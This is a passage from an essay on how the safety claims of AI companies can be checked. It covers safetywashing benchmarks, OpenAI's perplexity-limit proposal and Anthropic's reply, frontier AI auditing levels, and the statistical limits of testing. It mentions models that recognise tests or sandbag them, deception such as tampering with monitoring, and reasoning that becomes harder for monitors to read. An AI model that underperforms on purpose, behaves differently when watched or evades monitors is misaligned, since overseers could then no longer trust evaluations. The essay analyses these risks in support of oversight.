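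Computing capacity is the closest match to methane. Data centres are large and need cooling equipment that is visible from above, so analysts can estimate how much power a site could use. But an image doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and capacity measures what a company could build, not how safely it works. The company has to supply that information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. In it, Anthropic also concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

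Anyone can question a released model and publish the answers, but companies also have models they don't release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it.

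Incidents are good evidence when the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list. After excluding minor cases and those that did not involve the most advanced general-purpose systems, it sorted all the rest into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. These categories give critics a shared vocabulary, but a count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the systems. If incidents double while use triples, for example, the systems may have become safer.

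### When a safety score measures capability

AI developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A higher score on a safety benchmark can simply mean the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested 26 chat models to see how often this happens.

They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the difference between the models as possible, about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that more capable models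 tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

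The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than the capability tests typically tracked one another. A company that trains a bigger model can expect its TruthfulQA score to rise even without any safety work, and can then advertise the rise as progress on safety.

A model that knows more probably does repeat fewer myths, so the higher score isn't false. But the same knowledge could make the model more useful to a criminal. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, not whether it acts accordingly. On the sycophancy benchmark, which tests behaviour, the more capable models did worse.

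Companies sometimes ignore a benchmark's limits. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a section that its creators included only for comparison. That section had a 77 percent correlation with capability, yet according to *Safetywashing*, Google DeepMind presented its results as a measure of safety. The clothing coalition behind the Higg Index made a similar mistake when it used a cotton study for a comparison that the study's authors had warned against.

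The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. It would be better to judge safety work by comparing a model with others of about the same capability, much as researchers compared forest projects with similar forests elsewhere.

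In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether a benchmark supports a company's claim by asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65 percent. They conclude that a high score shows a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not that it has the "graduate-level reasoning" some developers claim. Safety researchers have also used GPQA in experiments on how people might supervise models that know more than they do. Ren's team found that GPQA scores have a 78 percent correlation with capability.

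A 2026 paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the term more broadly, for the tendency of current tests to make language models look safer than they are in use. It describes five ways this happens and turns them into a checklist for auditors. The checklist could expose a weak test, but a better test would still have to work on models that may detect that they are being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

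Language models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them. OpenAI's chief scientist expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve (quoted by the forum user Davidmanheim, 2026, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, and other people could later find the code. A language model can learn from its training data what tests tend to look like, without anyone programming it to recognise them, so an inspector can't simply search its software for such code.

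Regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal partly by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to study what models do for real customers. But the company holds those records, and many of them contain private conversations, so outside testers can't study them independently, as they can a car's emissions.

Testing also has a statistical limit, even if the model never recognises a test. Suppose a tester gives a model *n* tasks and the model does nothing harmful. If its true rate of harmful behaviour is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

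If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests, its rate of harmful acts could still be as high as one in 1,000 tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, that would mean 10,000 harmful acts a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a harmful act. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Neither assumption is safe if the model can recognise tests or if customers use it in ways the testers did not foresee.

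### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a unit all AI companies could use to track how advanced their models are (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

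Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The published figures are logarithms of perplexity:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 40 percent scores 0.92, and one that gives it 50 percent scores 0.69, so lower is better. OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

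Most of that fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the score on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the way it was measured could have produced the shape of the curve.

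Perplexity could reveal progress that ordinary benchmarks miss, because it doesn't depend on testers guessing which skills a model will acquire. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He has not said where the first limit should be.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

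- **It misses later training.** Perplexity covers only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity score than its o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
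- **It is easy to manipulate.** A company could change its training so that the perplexity score looked worse without making the model less capable.
- **It could push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

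Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and made great progress in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models. If that also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

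The companies' scores aren't yet comparable either. Suppose two models each give the same word a 25 percent chance. One that treats the word as a single token scores 1.39, while one that splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50 percent chance averages 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

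Even a perfect version would measure capability, not safety. Two models with the same perplexity could have very different safeguards. Capability and safety are related, however. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so falling perplexity may be a sign that this safeguard is getting weaker.

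Outsiders also can't check the perplexity figures OpenAI reports, because customers get the finished model rather than the version OpenAI scored, and they don't have the private code it was tested on. For now, the public has to trust the companies' own figures, as it once did with methane emissions.

### What auditors could check

Access to a company's records would allow outsiders to check claims that leave no trace in public. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would use confidential information to check the leading developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance:

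| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with sample logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
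| 3. High | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

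Companies could already commission a level 1 audit when the paper appeared in January 2026. The researchers expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A level 2 audit would be enough to check many of the claims now in dispute. If a company says it monitors its internal tests, auditors could read a sample of the logs and interview the people responsible. They could also confirm that the model they examined was the one the company released, which auditors at level 1 take largely on trust.

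At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested and published. Most assessments also covered a system at only one point in time, although companies often update their systems.

Access has improved since then, at least for a few evaluators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR warns that the risk report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, so readers still have to trust those who have seen it. Besides its work on the Hugging Face breach, METR has assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators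 from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

An auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company. Thorough tests of a public chatbot reveal little about a more powerful model that only staff can use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including how they use their computing power.

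Auditors may also lack independence. The researchers cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, and at level 3 they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, which would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to question their recommendation that every leading developer be audited, but not their account of what an auditor without access will miss.

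### Whether anyone could measure "safe enough"

Some of the difficulty would remain even if auditors could see everything. Climate scientists can link a tonne of methane to an amount of warming, but no accepted theory links a model's test results to the chance that it will cause a disaster. Pachocki acknowledges that companies may not be testing for the capabilities that appear next. Even the level 3 auditors, with access to every model, could miss an unknown weakness in the best available methods for making AI behave as intended. On this view, nobody yet knows what adequate safety is, so no measurement could show that a company has achieved it.

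This is a strong argument against any claim to have proved that a very capable model is safe. It also makes a general duty of safety harder to enforce. The Dutch order against Shell failed on appeal partly because the judges could not quantify the company's duty. A court deciding how safe an AI model must be would have even less basis for an answer.

Most safety claims are narrower than "this model is safe". A company may say that it tested a model for a particular danger, that its staff monitored the test, or that it followed its own rules before the release. An auditor with access can check each of these claims without a theory of what counts as safe enough. Some greenwashing claims were checked in this way, without any new measurement. Showing that DWS's American analysts often left ESG research out of their notes did not require deciding how much ESG research is enough, and the Paris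 court ruled against TotalEnergies without deciding whether its plan would lead to carbon neutrality.

Critics can also make progress on something they can't observe. Researchers studying forest credits used comparison forests that were good enough to reveal over-crediting. But they could test their methods on actual losses, because forests disappear every year in thousands of places. AI researchers have no such record for the worst disasters people fear, because those have not happened.

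Failures smaller than a catastrophe are common enough to test a developer's predictions. A developer could predict how often its agents will break a particular rule over the next three months, and auditors could compare the prediction with the logs. If such predictions were repeatedly wrong, there would be good reason to doubt the developer's other assurances, though accurate predictions would not rule out a catastrophe.

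The law can also put the burden of proof on the company, as it did when Norway's regulator asked Norrøna to support its claims about organic cotton. Under the same rule, an AI company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to stop advertising it as safe, even if nobody could show that it was dangerous.
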